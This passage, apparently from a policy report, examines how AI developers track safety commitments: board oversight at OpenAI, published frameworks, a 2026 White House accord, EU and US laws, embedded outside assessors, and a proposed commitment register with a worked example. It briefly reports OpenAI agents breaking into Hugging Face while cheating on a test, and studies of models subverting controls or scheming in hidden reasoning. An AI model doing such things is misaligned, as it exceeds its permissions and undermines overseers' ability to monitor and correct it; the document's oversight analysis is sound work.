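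This means the person who wants to release a model doesn't also write the advice on whether it is safe. But the advisers are part of management. The same group helps design the framework, applies it to models and monitors whether the company follows it, so it would struggle to judge its own performance. The IIA would want somebody else to check whether the group's advice was good and whether the chief executive carried out the recommendations he had accepted.

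The board's Safety and Security Committee is the more independent check. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee major releases and could delay them until the company had addressed safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, became its chair. Few published arrangements give directors such a specific power over releases, but even a much larger power can be hard to use. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned as chief executive within days.

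### The firing of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had unusual legal power because they ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors couldn't vote them out. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chair, and he resigned that day.

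The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Five days after his dismissal, Altman was set to return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

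A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board found that it followed a breakdown of trust, and that concerns about product safety hadn't caused it. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require them to remove him. OpenAI commissioned the review and published only a summary of it.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors therefore couldn't know how well those processes were working. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded by pointing to the law firm's findings. If Toner is right, the directors lacked the information that a tracking team with its own route to the board should provide.

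Better information might also have helped employees judge the directors' decision. The directors gave the public and the staff almost no evidence for it, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a one-sentence accusation. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that relied heavily on material from another executive. A dated record kept by somebody outside the dispute would have been more convincing than a participant's memo. But employees who stood to lose a lot of money might have supported Altman anyway.

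The crisis also suggests that a board needs powers short of dismissing the chief executive. A director who thinks a safeguard is unfinished may hesitate to start a fight over who runs the company, but will probably find it easier to support a three-week delay. Staff are also less likely to threaten to resign over a delay. The power that OpenAI gave its safety committee in 2024 is therefore more useful than dismissal for enforcing individual commitments, although a chief executive with enough support from staff and investors could still pressure the directors not to use it.

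### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review and approve the company's plan for responding when a model approaches a dangerous capability. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, also periodically reviews how the company implements the framework. A committee brings in more points of view than a single officer, but Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads this one, so it is as close to the work as Anthropic's officer is.

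Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so it already has internal auditors who report to a committee of its board. They could examine whether DeepMind follows its safety framework, but the framework doesn't assign them that job.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams assess a model's risks, with help from reviewers in other fields where necessary. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release. The framework does not specify who would later check that staff had kept the required safeguards in place.

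xAI's framework of August 2025 has the least developed arrangements. The company planned to name "risk owners", who would be responsible for dealing with particular risks. It also planned to review its own compliance and to let employees report breaches anonymously. Risk owners would give a tracker somebody to question when work is late, but they can't be the trackers themselves.

None of these documents describes a separate team that tracks safety commitments without taking part in the work or the decisions. That fits Schuett's 2023 finding that no leading developer seemed to have an internal audit team checking its risk management. The table compares the published arrangements.

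| Developer and date of the rules | Who monitors compliance | Who decides | Who receives the findings | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with a roughly annual outside review of procedure | The chief executive and the officer | The board and the trust, usually after the decision | The board and the trust must approve some Risk Reports |
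| OpenAI, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive, with oversight by a board committee | The board |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The AGI Safety Council | Internal councils | Not described | Not described |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not described | A leadership team | The leadership team | Not described |
| xAI, August 2025 | The company itself, with anonymous reports from staff | Not clearly described | Not described | Not described |

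## Agreements, laws and outside assessors

All five of these developers have since promised to set up a team that checks their safety controls. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, as did the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is not legally binding, and although several laws are, most of them require less. OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun bringing in outsiders to examine safety work from inside the company.

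### The accord's four layers

The accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

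Suppose a developer has an alarm that should go off when a model in training tries to reach the internet. Engineers run the alarm, and the internal team tests it by staging an attempt. The outside auditor repeats some of those tests. If the alarm fails in March and again in May, the directors on the committee will have two reports from people who don't run the alarm, and can ask the engineers why they haven't fixed it.

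Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to The National Law Review, it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the accord only suggests companies "should" have the four layers, although the signatories also wrote that they were committed to them. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had previously promised to.

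Critics quoted by NEPM doubted that companies could police themselves. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He may be right about the risks, but the accord still changes what outsiders can ask for, because five developers have now agreed in writing that they should have an internal team to check their controls and that directors should receive its reports.

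The accord covers only its signatories. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index didn't sign, and all four are based in China or France. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says a new American developer could also ignore the accord. Courts might come to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, but that would take years of litigation.

### What the accord leaves open about the internal team

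The companies promised to "empower" the internal team without listing any powers. The accord doesn't specify who appoints the team's head, sets her pay or can dismiss her, and it gives her no right to see records. A company could put the team under its head of research, who might then edit the team's reports before they reached the board committee.

The team's job is also ambiguous, because it has to "ensure" that the company fixes any problems. That could mean following up until someone else has fixed them, or being responsible for the repairs. If the team is responsible for the repairs, an open problem is its own failure, so it has a reason to mark the problem closed before it is fixed. The IIA avoids this by making managers responsible for repairs and auditors responsible for reporting whether the repairs were made.

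The accord's biggest gap for commitment tracking is that it calls for the team to check only controls on models, which are just some of the things developers promise. A team could confirm that every alarm works without noticing that the company had postponed a security project, published a safety report three weeks late, or dropped a promise to pause. A company is free to have the team track these other promises too.

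According to the National Law Review, the accord also doesn't specify the outside auditor's qualifications, standards of independence or testing methods, and doesn't require the results to be published. The Review adds that the accord doesn't prescribe what the board committee must do about a serious problem. A company could therefore hire a friendly firm for two weeks, keep the report private, and claim to have complied.

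Some of this could reasonably be left open, because Nvidia and Anthropic do very different work and a rule that suits one may not suit the other. The Cato Institute likes that companies can choose their auditors without the government having to license them. But rules about who can dismiss the head of the team would suit almost any company and take only a few sentences to write.

### The dates announced in December

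On December 3, 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates. The table is based on the White House's statement, as CNA (2026) quotes it.

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| By December 31, 2026 | Set up a team inside the company and appoint an outside auditor, both "to monitor model safety" |
| By December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
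| By January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| By January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

These dates turn a vague promise into four milestones, which is an improvement. But the order is a little awkward, because the team and the auditor have to be in place a month before the standards they will presumably check against. That could work well if the team spends January pointing out where the draft standards are too vague to test.

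The committee's meeting has the same deadline as the standards. If the standards arrive on January 31 and the directors meet on January 20, the directors can confirm that the company has a team and an auditor but not whether its controls meet the standards. Even a meeting on the last day would be too early for much testing. The first review will therefore mostly cover outputs, and the directors will need a second one to check whether the controls work.

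The wording of the first milestone also makes it easy to meet. The accord describes a team that checks controls, but the December statement describes one that monitors model safety, which safety researchers at every leading developer already do. A company could rename an existing group and announce it on December 31. To tell whether anything had changed, an outsider would need to know whether the team's members run any of the controls they check, and whether an executive can keep their findings from the board.

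### What the laws require

The European Union comes closest to requiring an internal checker. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could cause large-scale harm. A developer can show that it complies by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and a developer that breaks the Act's rules for these models faces fines of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

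Under one of the code's commitments, signatories assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk. Someone at board level oversees the company's risk management, executives own the risks, and another executive, who can't also run the research or products that create the risk, supports and monitors the work. The fourth responsibility is assurance, which means telling the board or a similar independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate. The code suggests giving this to someone like a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit team or equivalent, and by outside assurance where appropriate.

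This is almost the three lines model, but phrases such as "as appropriate" give companies a lot of discretion. Signatories must also review at least once a year whether they have followed their own safety framework, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. This is a form of commitment tracking, but the code doesn't require it to be independent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

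Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 came out a year after the code but still describes no internal audit team. The company may have assigned the responsibility in documents it shares with EU regulators, or it may consider its existing arrangements equivalent. The versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks compared earlier are older than the code, so they show little about how those companies responded to it.

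California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on developers publishing truthful information. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also describe how they use outside assessors and how their internal governance ensures that the framework is carried out, but the law doesn't require an independent checker inside or outside the company. A company that makes a materially false statement about its compliance can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

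SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its own framework for as long as the framework is in force. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking the law. The law also requires companies to let staff who work on these risks report dangers anonymously, and to tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. The quarterly updates that Anthropic promises its board are therefore not purely voluntary.

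New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same approach. Developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing power, so the main deterrent is probably the publicity of a lawsuit.

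Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. Annual audits would help with tracking because they give developers a reason to keep their evidence in order. How much the auditors find will depend partly on whether developers can choose and replace them. Letting audited companies do so was the main flaw in Gujarat's old system.

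| Rule | Legal force | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | An internal checker, with external ones where appropriate |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Truthful publication |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Truthful publication |
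| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits required from 2028 | An external checker |

The accord is the only one of the five that explicitly calls for both an internal team and an external auditor. It is also the only one not backed by law.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, because American law forbids companies from deceiving their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Cato Institute notes that the signatories may have given the FTC grounds to act if they break their commitments, because they made them public.

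The case would be strongest if a company misdescribed something it was already doing. For example, a developer would be making a false statement about a present fact if it announced on December 31 that an independent team now checks its controls, when that team is the engineers who run them. It would be harder to act against a company whose board committee failed to meet in January if the company had only said it would aim for that. A court might also struggle to call a claim of "robust" controls false, because the word is so vague.

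The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. It could point to a bank that chose a model because its developer promised independent checks, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday may never have heard of the accord. Investors could also sue companies that mislead them about something important. Google, Meta and Nvidia sell shares to the public, and Anthropic has filed to do so.

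Even a successful case can take years to lead to a large fine, and a dangerous model could spread worldwide in far less time. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek large fines only if the company breaks the order. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, but it didn't agree to pay a $5 billion penalty until 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement.

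The Cato Institute has the opposite worry, that the government might punish companies too freely. The accord doesn't settle whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or which agency decides whether controls are robust. An administration could use that uncertainty against a developer it dislikes. More specific commitments would help with both problems, because it would be easier to prove that a company broke them and harder to accuse one that didn't.

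But the threat of a lawsuit may also discourage companies from making specific commitments. A lawyer who reads "we will do X by June" may suggest "we aim to do X" instead. She may also dislike an internal record of every missed milestone, since a court could order the company to hand it over. SB 53 gives her a reason to accept the record anyway, because a company that had someone check its claims before publishing them can argue more convincingly that it acted in good faith, unless the record shows that it ignored the checker's findings.

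### OpenAI's embedded assessors

For years, developers have hired outsiders to test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described these tests as a way to confirm its safety claims and protect against blind spots. Most of these tests examined a finished or nearly finished model. An embedded assessor instead works inside the company under agreed access, and can look at how the company trains and monitors its models.

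Pressure for this grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help debug them, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Depending on the task, the assessors may see source code, training data,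 monitoring systems and saved versions of unreleased models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives more detail about Apollo's part. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion", in which a model tries to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. They will study whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, and whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models. They will also check whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This last check is close to an auditor's role under the accord, because it is about whether a safeguard works.

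Goodfire's role is less like an auditor's. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish its findings. Someone else would have to judge whether the debugging succeeded.

OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the accord, but the four assignments, as described, cover only part of what the accord asks for. They all concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None deals with preventing people from using a model to make biological or chemical weapons, a risk the accord names, or checks whether OpenAI has kept its other promises. OpenAI calls this a first phase and has used other outside testers, so it could fill the gaps.

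### The dispute over access

Critics accept that the assessors are competent but say the assessors have too little access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts one of Apollo's assessors, the assessor has to tell OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation.

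That last restriction is the most worrying. An employee who thinks a safeguard doesn't work may be willing to tell an outsider quietly, but much less willing once her employer knows she wants to talk. She could complain through OpenAI's official channels, but the assessors would miss the casual remarks that often show an inspector where to look. A company that wanted to hide a problem could also keep the people who know about it off the list.

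OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, described the access as deep and said it covered what matters most for the safety claims in question. There are good reasons for limits, since internal messages contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety, but OpenAI could have offered a restricted way to search them.

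Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose its partners well, but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy because it doesn't define how much access an auditor needs.

A tracking team would record the accord and the pledge as two commitments. OpenAI has probably made progress on the accord, at least for alignment. The pledge has not yet been met, because an outsider who needs approval to talk to colleagues and can't read their messages has far less access than an employee. Altman set no deadline, so it is too early to call the pledge broken. The team could ask OpenAI either to set a date for fuller access or to announce that it no longer intends to provide it.

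### The October dismissals

In October, between the pledge and the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise now looked like "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

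OpenAI says it has made a start with the programme and will go further. Boise State Public Radio reports no explanation from the company for the dismissals. The employees' worry about the evaluators doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed them for raising it, and a company can have reasons for a dismissal that it can't discuss in public. Korbak's dispute with his former employer doesn't make him wrong about the access either, since the published terms largely support him on that.

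Whatever the reason, the episode shows how much outside investigators depend on insiders who know which records exist and can explain confusing results. If the company can dismiss such a person without giving an independent body its reasons, the next contact may be more careful about what she volunteers.

### Anthropic, Accenture and commercial ties

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic has said that evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and speaking with staff. Anthropic promises more access than OpenAI offers.

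Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. If a harsh report damaged that partnership, Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation fee. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the developers they assess.

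Accountants have had the same problem. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Paying the auditor from a separate fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, wouldn't have been enough at Enron, because Andersen could still have lost the consulting work.

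Accenture has some advantages as an assessor. It has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic, whereas a small safety organisation that got most of its income from one developer might not. It also has more staff than any nonprofit in the field. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay for their own work. Outsiders would find those pilots easier to trust, particularly if the nonprofits and Accenture examined some of the same questions.

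A developer can still influence an assessor that refuses payment. Under an unpaid agreement, METR assessed how much Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit METR's summary. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement, so readers can take it into account.

### Four levels of assurance

An "external auditor" or "embedded assessor" might briefly review some documents or spend months inside a company. To make these differences clearer, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, outsiders can be more confident in the auditor's conclusions.

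The first level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, roughly like the better outside tests that developers already commission. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the organisation as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to aim for this level soon. At the third, auditors have deeper access and rely less on what the company tells them. The fourth is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, and would be strong enough to support a treaty between governments that don't trust each other.

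OpenAI's programme probably falls between the first two levels. Its assessors see code and training data that ordinary testers don't, but they work on narrow questions for a limited time, and OpenAI controls most of their contact with staff. The accord doesn't specify a level, so a signatory could comply by meeting the least demanding one.

The levels describe the quality of the check, not its result, so an auditor could examine a company at the third level and conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor. A level is more informative when it applies to a single claim, because an auditor might have strong evidence that an alarm works but much weaker evidence that only approved staff can switch it off.

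### What outsiders and insiders each add

Outside assessors' greatest advantage is that they can speak publicly. METR could tell the public that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast its AI development was accelerating, while an employee who published the same conclusion without permission could lose her job. OpenAI can remove confidential information before its assessors publish, but it has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. Apollo can therefore at least warn readers when it couldn't see enough to reach a firm conclusion.

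The other advantage of outside assessors, when it exists, is that their pay doesn't come from the developer. But a consultant who hopes the developer will renew her contract could be less free than an internal auditor whom only the board can dismiss.

Insiders see more of the daily work than outside assessors do. An internal tracker can read the messages in which engineers discuss a delay, attend the meeting where a manager cuts a project's staff, and ask about it the same day. An outside assessor who can speak only to approved contacts may hear about the delay only after the deadline, if at all.

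Insiders can also remember what the company promised. Apollo's team began a four-month project in November 2026, so it will probably leave around March 2027. OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research runs until July 2027, but an assessor with a narrow question about subversion has no reason to look it up. Insiders forget too, especially when the staff who made a promise resign or the company disbands their team, so this advantage depends on somebody keeping a written record.

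Few people have the skills to judge whether a model would secretly resist its developers, and many of them work at organisations such as Apollo and METR. Tracking 50 commitments for three years takes patience and constant access, so employees are better placed to do it. An outside assessor could then re-check a sample of the commitments that employees had closed and publish how often the assessor disagreed.

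## How tracking could work inside an AI developer

Before an employee can track 50 commitments for three years, the company has to decide what she may examine, who will help her, how often she will check, and which secrets she may see. Gomez and colleagues compare and rate the options for each decision. They write about internal audit as a whole, and commitment tracking would be a small part of that. Their ratings are judgements based largely on other industries, because AI developers have little experience with internal audit teams.

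### What to check

An auditor can examine a model, the systems around it, or how people make decisions about it. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that could help criminals carry out a major cyberattack. If the auditor examines the model, she learns whether the tests for that ability are any good and whether the safeguards block dangerous answers. If she examines the systems, she learns whether staff would notice a criminal who got past the safeguards and how quickly they could cut him off. If she examines the decisions, she learns whether the people who approved the release had seen the test results and whether anyone objected.

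Gomez and colleagues think that examining the model gives the most direct evidence of danger. It is also the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release, and the results go out of date quickly because attackers keep finding new methods. Ordinary security auditors can do much of the work of examining systems, and their findings last longer, but they can't tell how often the safeguards fail. Examining decisions is cheapest, since it takes mostly interviews and documents, but the documents can look fine when the practice isn't. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax had written policies for handling security incidents, but hackers got in through a flaw that it knew about and hadn't fixed.

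A commitment tracker spends most of her time on documents and decisions, so she could easily have been wrong about Equifax. She should therefore test some controls directly. One of the tests that Gomez and colleagues suggest takes little expertise. Engineers can compute a short code, or fingerprint, from a model's files, and the code changes if anyone alters them. If the released model's fingerprint differs from that of the model the safety team tested, the company has released a version it didn't test.

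### Who should do the checking

An AI developer could employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm to do everything, or employ a head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the company, can follow a problem for years, and can examine confidential information on its secure computers. But outsiders may not trust their conclusions, and few people know both auditing and AI. An outside firm can start quickly and has experience of other companies. However, it would need confidential information that the developer may not want to share, and without that information it might be able to judge only the written rules.

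Gomez and colleagues think the mixed arrangement gives a developer the most flexibility. The head of audit plans the work and reports to the board. She hires a specialist for questions that require one, such as whether a test for sabotage by a model is sound, and can withhold the most sensitive evidence from the specialist. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk worked similarly. METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect all the underlying evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but METR had to trust the responses.

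Mixed teams also need more coordination. If a specialist finds a fault that the head of audit considers minor, somebody has to decide whose view goes in the report. The simplest option would be to give the board both views.

Gomez and colleagues rate the risk to independence as low when an outside firm does everything. That rating seems too low, because the factories in Gujarat chose and paid outside auditors and got false reports. But Gomez and colleagues warn about firms that also sell consulting, and their preference for a mixed team doesn't depend on the rating.

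A developer can also change the arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, relied entirely on outside auditors in 2018, then moved to a mix of outside and in-house auditors, and had a largely in-house team by 2024. An AI developer in a hurry could also start with outside auditors, but it should appoint an in-house head of audit first, because someone inside has to keep track of what the company promised.

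### How often to check, and with what access

In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. A developer with a major release every 110 days would release about three models between annual audits. Checking everything each quarter would take too much of the engineers' time, so Gomez and colleagues recommend different intervals for different risks. The rules about who approves a release change slowly, so an annual check is usually enough. After a serious incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, auditors could return every few months until they are satisfied with the fixes. They could also do a narrow review in six to eight weeks.

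Software can check some controls continuously, such as whether only approved staff opened the model weights. This saves engineers from answering the same request every month. But the software takes a lot of effort to set up, and somebody has to check that it works, because a monitor that finds no problems may be broken.

The IIA wants auditors to see everything they need, but giving more people access to a model's weights makes theft easier. Gomez and colleagues rank information by how much harm a leak could do. Organisation charts and policies are fairly harmless. Descriptions of how controls work could help an attacker avoid them, and interviews and incident records may reveal where staff ignore the rules. Model weights and system logs are the most sensitive.

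Unfortunately, the sensitive material is often the best evidence. An auditor can learn what the company intended from a policy, but she can learn what staff did only from interviews, incident records and logs. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

A developer can limit the risk of leaks by giving auditors different levels of access. Generalists could read policies on ordinary company computers, while a few technical specialists examine the weights in a "clean room", where they can't copy files, take screenshots or use the internet. When OpenAI let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, to look for scheming, it limited both how long Apollo had access and how much it could read. If a company refuses even restricted access, the auditors should offer only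 limited assurance.

A commitment tracker would rarely need the weights themselves. She would need policies, incident records, some logs, and the freedom to talk to anyone.

### A register of commitments

The rest of this design is illustrative and doesn't describe any company's practice. Its time limits are guesses that a company would have to adjust. The tracking team keeps one register with an entry for every safety commitment, public or internal.

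| Field | What the tracking team records |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | The text of the promise, copied from every document that contains it |
| Type | Dated, continuing, conditional or aspirational |
| Owner | One named person |
| Milestones | The steps and their original dates |
| Evidence required | What would prove each milestone, agreed before the work starts |
| Last check | Who checked, when, and what she examined |
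| Status | Open, overdue, met, met late, missed or withdrawn |
| Revisions | The old and new versions, the reason, the date, and who approved the change |

The evidence field will probably cause the most arguments, and it is much better to have them early. Anthropic's goal on finding jailbreaks is a good example of naming the evidence in advance. In February 2026, the company wrote that it would judge success through a report comparing its own findings with those from its bug bounty. When it declared the goal complete in October, a tracker would have known to ask for that report.

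Some commitments need a tracker to ask for a deadline. Under the alignment goal that Anthropic later retired, its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary internal use of a new model before staff had finished auditing it. The company then had to complete the audit "within a reasonable period of time", but without a date the audit could never become overdue. Each time the officer gave such an approval, a tracker could have asked him for a number of days and entered the resulting date as a milestone.

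Each promise also needs its own entry, so that the record shows when each was kept. Anthropic's archive lists May 5, 2026 as the completion date of its goal on customer data, but that goal contained two promises, and staff had kept the first by March 29.

The list of statuses leaves out "overdue but progressing", the label the IMF uses for late actions. Almost every late project is progressing a little, so the label gives a director hardly any information. The owner can describe the progress in her explanation.

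### Rules for closure and delay

When the owner thinks she has met a milestone, she proposes closing it and supplies the evidence. The tracker has five working days to accept the proposal, reject it, or ask for something specific. If the tracker rejects it, the owner can add her side of the dispute to the entry, but the milestone stays open.

The record keeps the original deadline even after a revision is approved. For example, the entry for Phase 1 of Anthropic's security research would show both the original deadline and the revised one, which was 138 days later. A director could then see that the company had recorded completion by the revised deadline.

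When an owner misses a deadline, she has seven days to explain the delay and forecast when she will finish. After 14 days, the matter goes to the executive above her, who can provide more staff or request a new deadline. If it is still unresolved after 30 days, it goes to a committee of the board, and the directors have another 14 days to answer in writing. These time limits still apply while the owner and tracker argue over the evidence, because otherwise an owner could gain time by proposing to close the commitment too early.

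The fixed deadline also protects the tracker, because everyone knows the rules required her to take the matter to the board.

The full process takes 44 days, or 40% of the time between major releases. That is too slow if a release depends on the work, so the directors should receive a list of any unmet commitments that affect a model at least two weeks before the decision to release it, even if the 30 days are not up.

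The directors must provide what the project needs, approve a new date, or withdraw the commitment; they can't just note the report. They must also give a reason for their decision and name the person responsible for the remaining risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a tracker applied these rules to Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal, which calls for the company, by January 1, 2027, to have central records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them. The goal and deadline are real, but the milestones, delay and board response in this example are invented.

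The tracker first has to resolve the goal's ambiguous wording. The title describes "moving toward" this state, which Anthropic could do by recording one more activity than before. In the text below it, Anthropic promises "comprehensive, centralized records", and later on the same page it lists "achieving" the state among the things it expects to have done before AI automates research. The public page also doesn't define "critical" activities. The tracker copies all three passages into the register and asks the owner to choose a test. They agree on the strictest reading and a written list of activities.

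| Invented milestone | Due | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| List the critical activities | July 15, 2026 | The tracker compares the list with records of which projects used the most computing power |
| Record every activity on the list | November 2, 2026 | She picks 100 jobs at random from the logs of the computing clusters and looks for each in the central records |
| Use AI to search the records | December 1, 2026 | Security staff stage incidents, and she counts how many cause an alert and how many of the alerts somebody investigates |
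| Complete the goal | January 1, 2027 | The earlier tests still succeed, and an administrator can't secretly delete an entry |

For the second milestone, the tracker has to choose the 100 jobs from the clusters' own logs. If she chose them from the central records, she would find all of them there, because her sample couldn't include a job that nobody recorded. If she finds all 100 jobs from the clusters' logs in the central records, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the logged jobs are missing from those records. This still wouldn't prove that the records are "comprehensive", because some critical activities, such as decisions in meetings, don't run on a cluster.

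AI models should carry out some of the staged incidents, since the goal covers worrying behaviour by models as well as staff. For example, an engineer could copy a protected file, and an AI agent could try to switch off a log. The test should measure how many alerts staff investigate as well as how many the system produces. If the system produces 300 alerts a day and staff can investigate only 40, they may miss the alert about a theft.

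On November 2 the owner proposes closing the second milestone. The tracker checks her 100 jobs and finds nine missing, all from a cluster that opened in September. The owner replies that the new cluster wasn't on the July list. The tracker rejects the closure because the list covers activities, not machines, and it includes training new models wherever that takes place.

By November 9 the owner has explained that two of her engineers moved to another project, and she expects to finish in late January. On November 16 the matter reaches her executive, who doesn't want to take the engineers off their new project, a model that is nearly ready for release. He asks for a new deadline of January 29. He can't approve it alone, because the goal is public and its final date would slip too.

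On December 2 the committee receives a single page with the original wording, the result of the sample, the owner's explanation and the executive's request. The directors have to decide whether the company can tolerate two more months of training runs that nobody is recording properly. They meet on December 14 and approve the new date, but require staff to keep manual records of every run on the new cluster until then. They name the executive as responsible for the remaining risk and instruct the company to announce the delay before January 1.

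The project is still late, and a tracker couldn't have sped it up. But the directors learned about the gap a month before the public deadline and reduced the risk in the meantime. They could also send their answer to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which, according to Anthropic, has had a formal right to regular briefings since April 2026. If the owner had judged her own milestone, she could have honestly reported that the records covered everything on the July list as she understood it.

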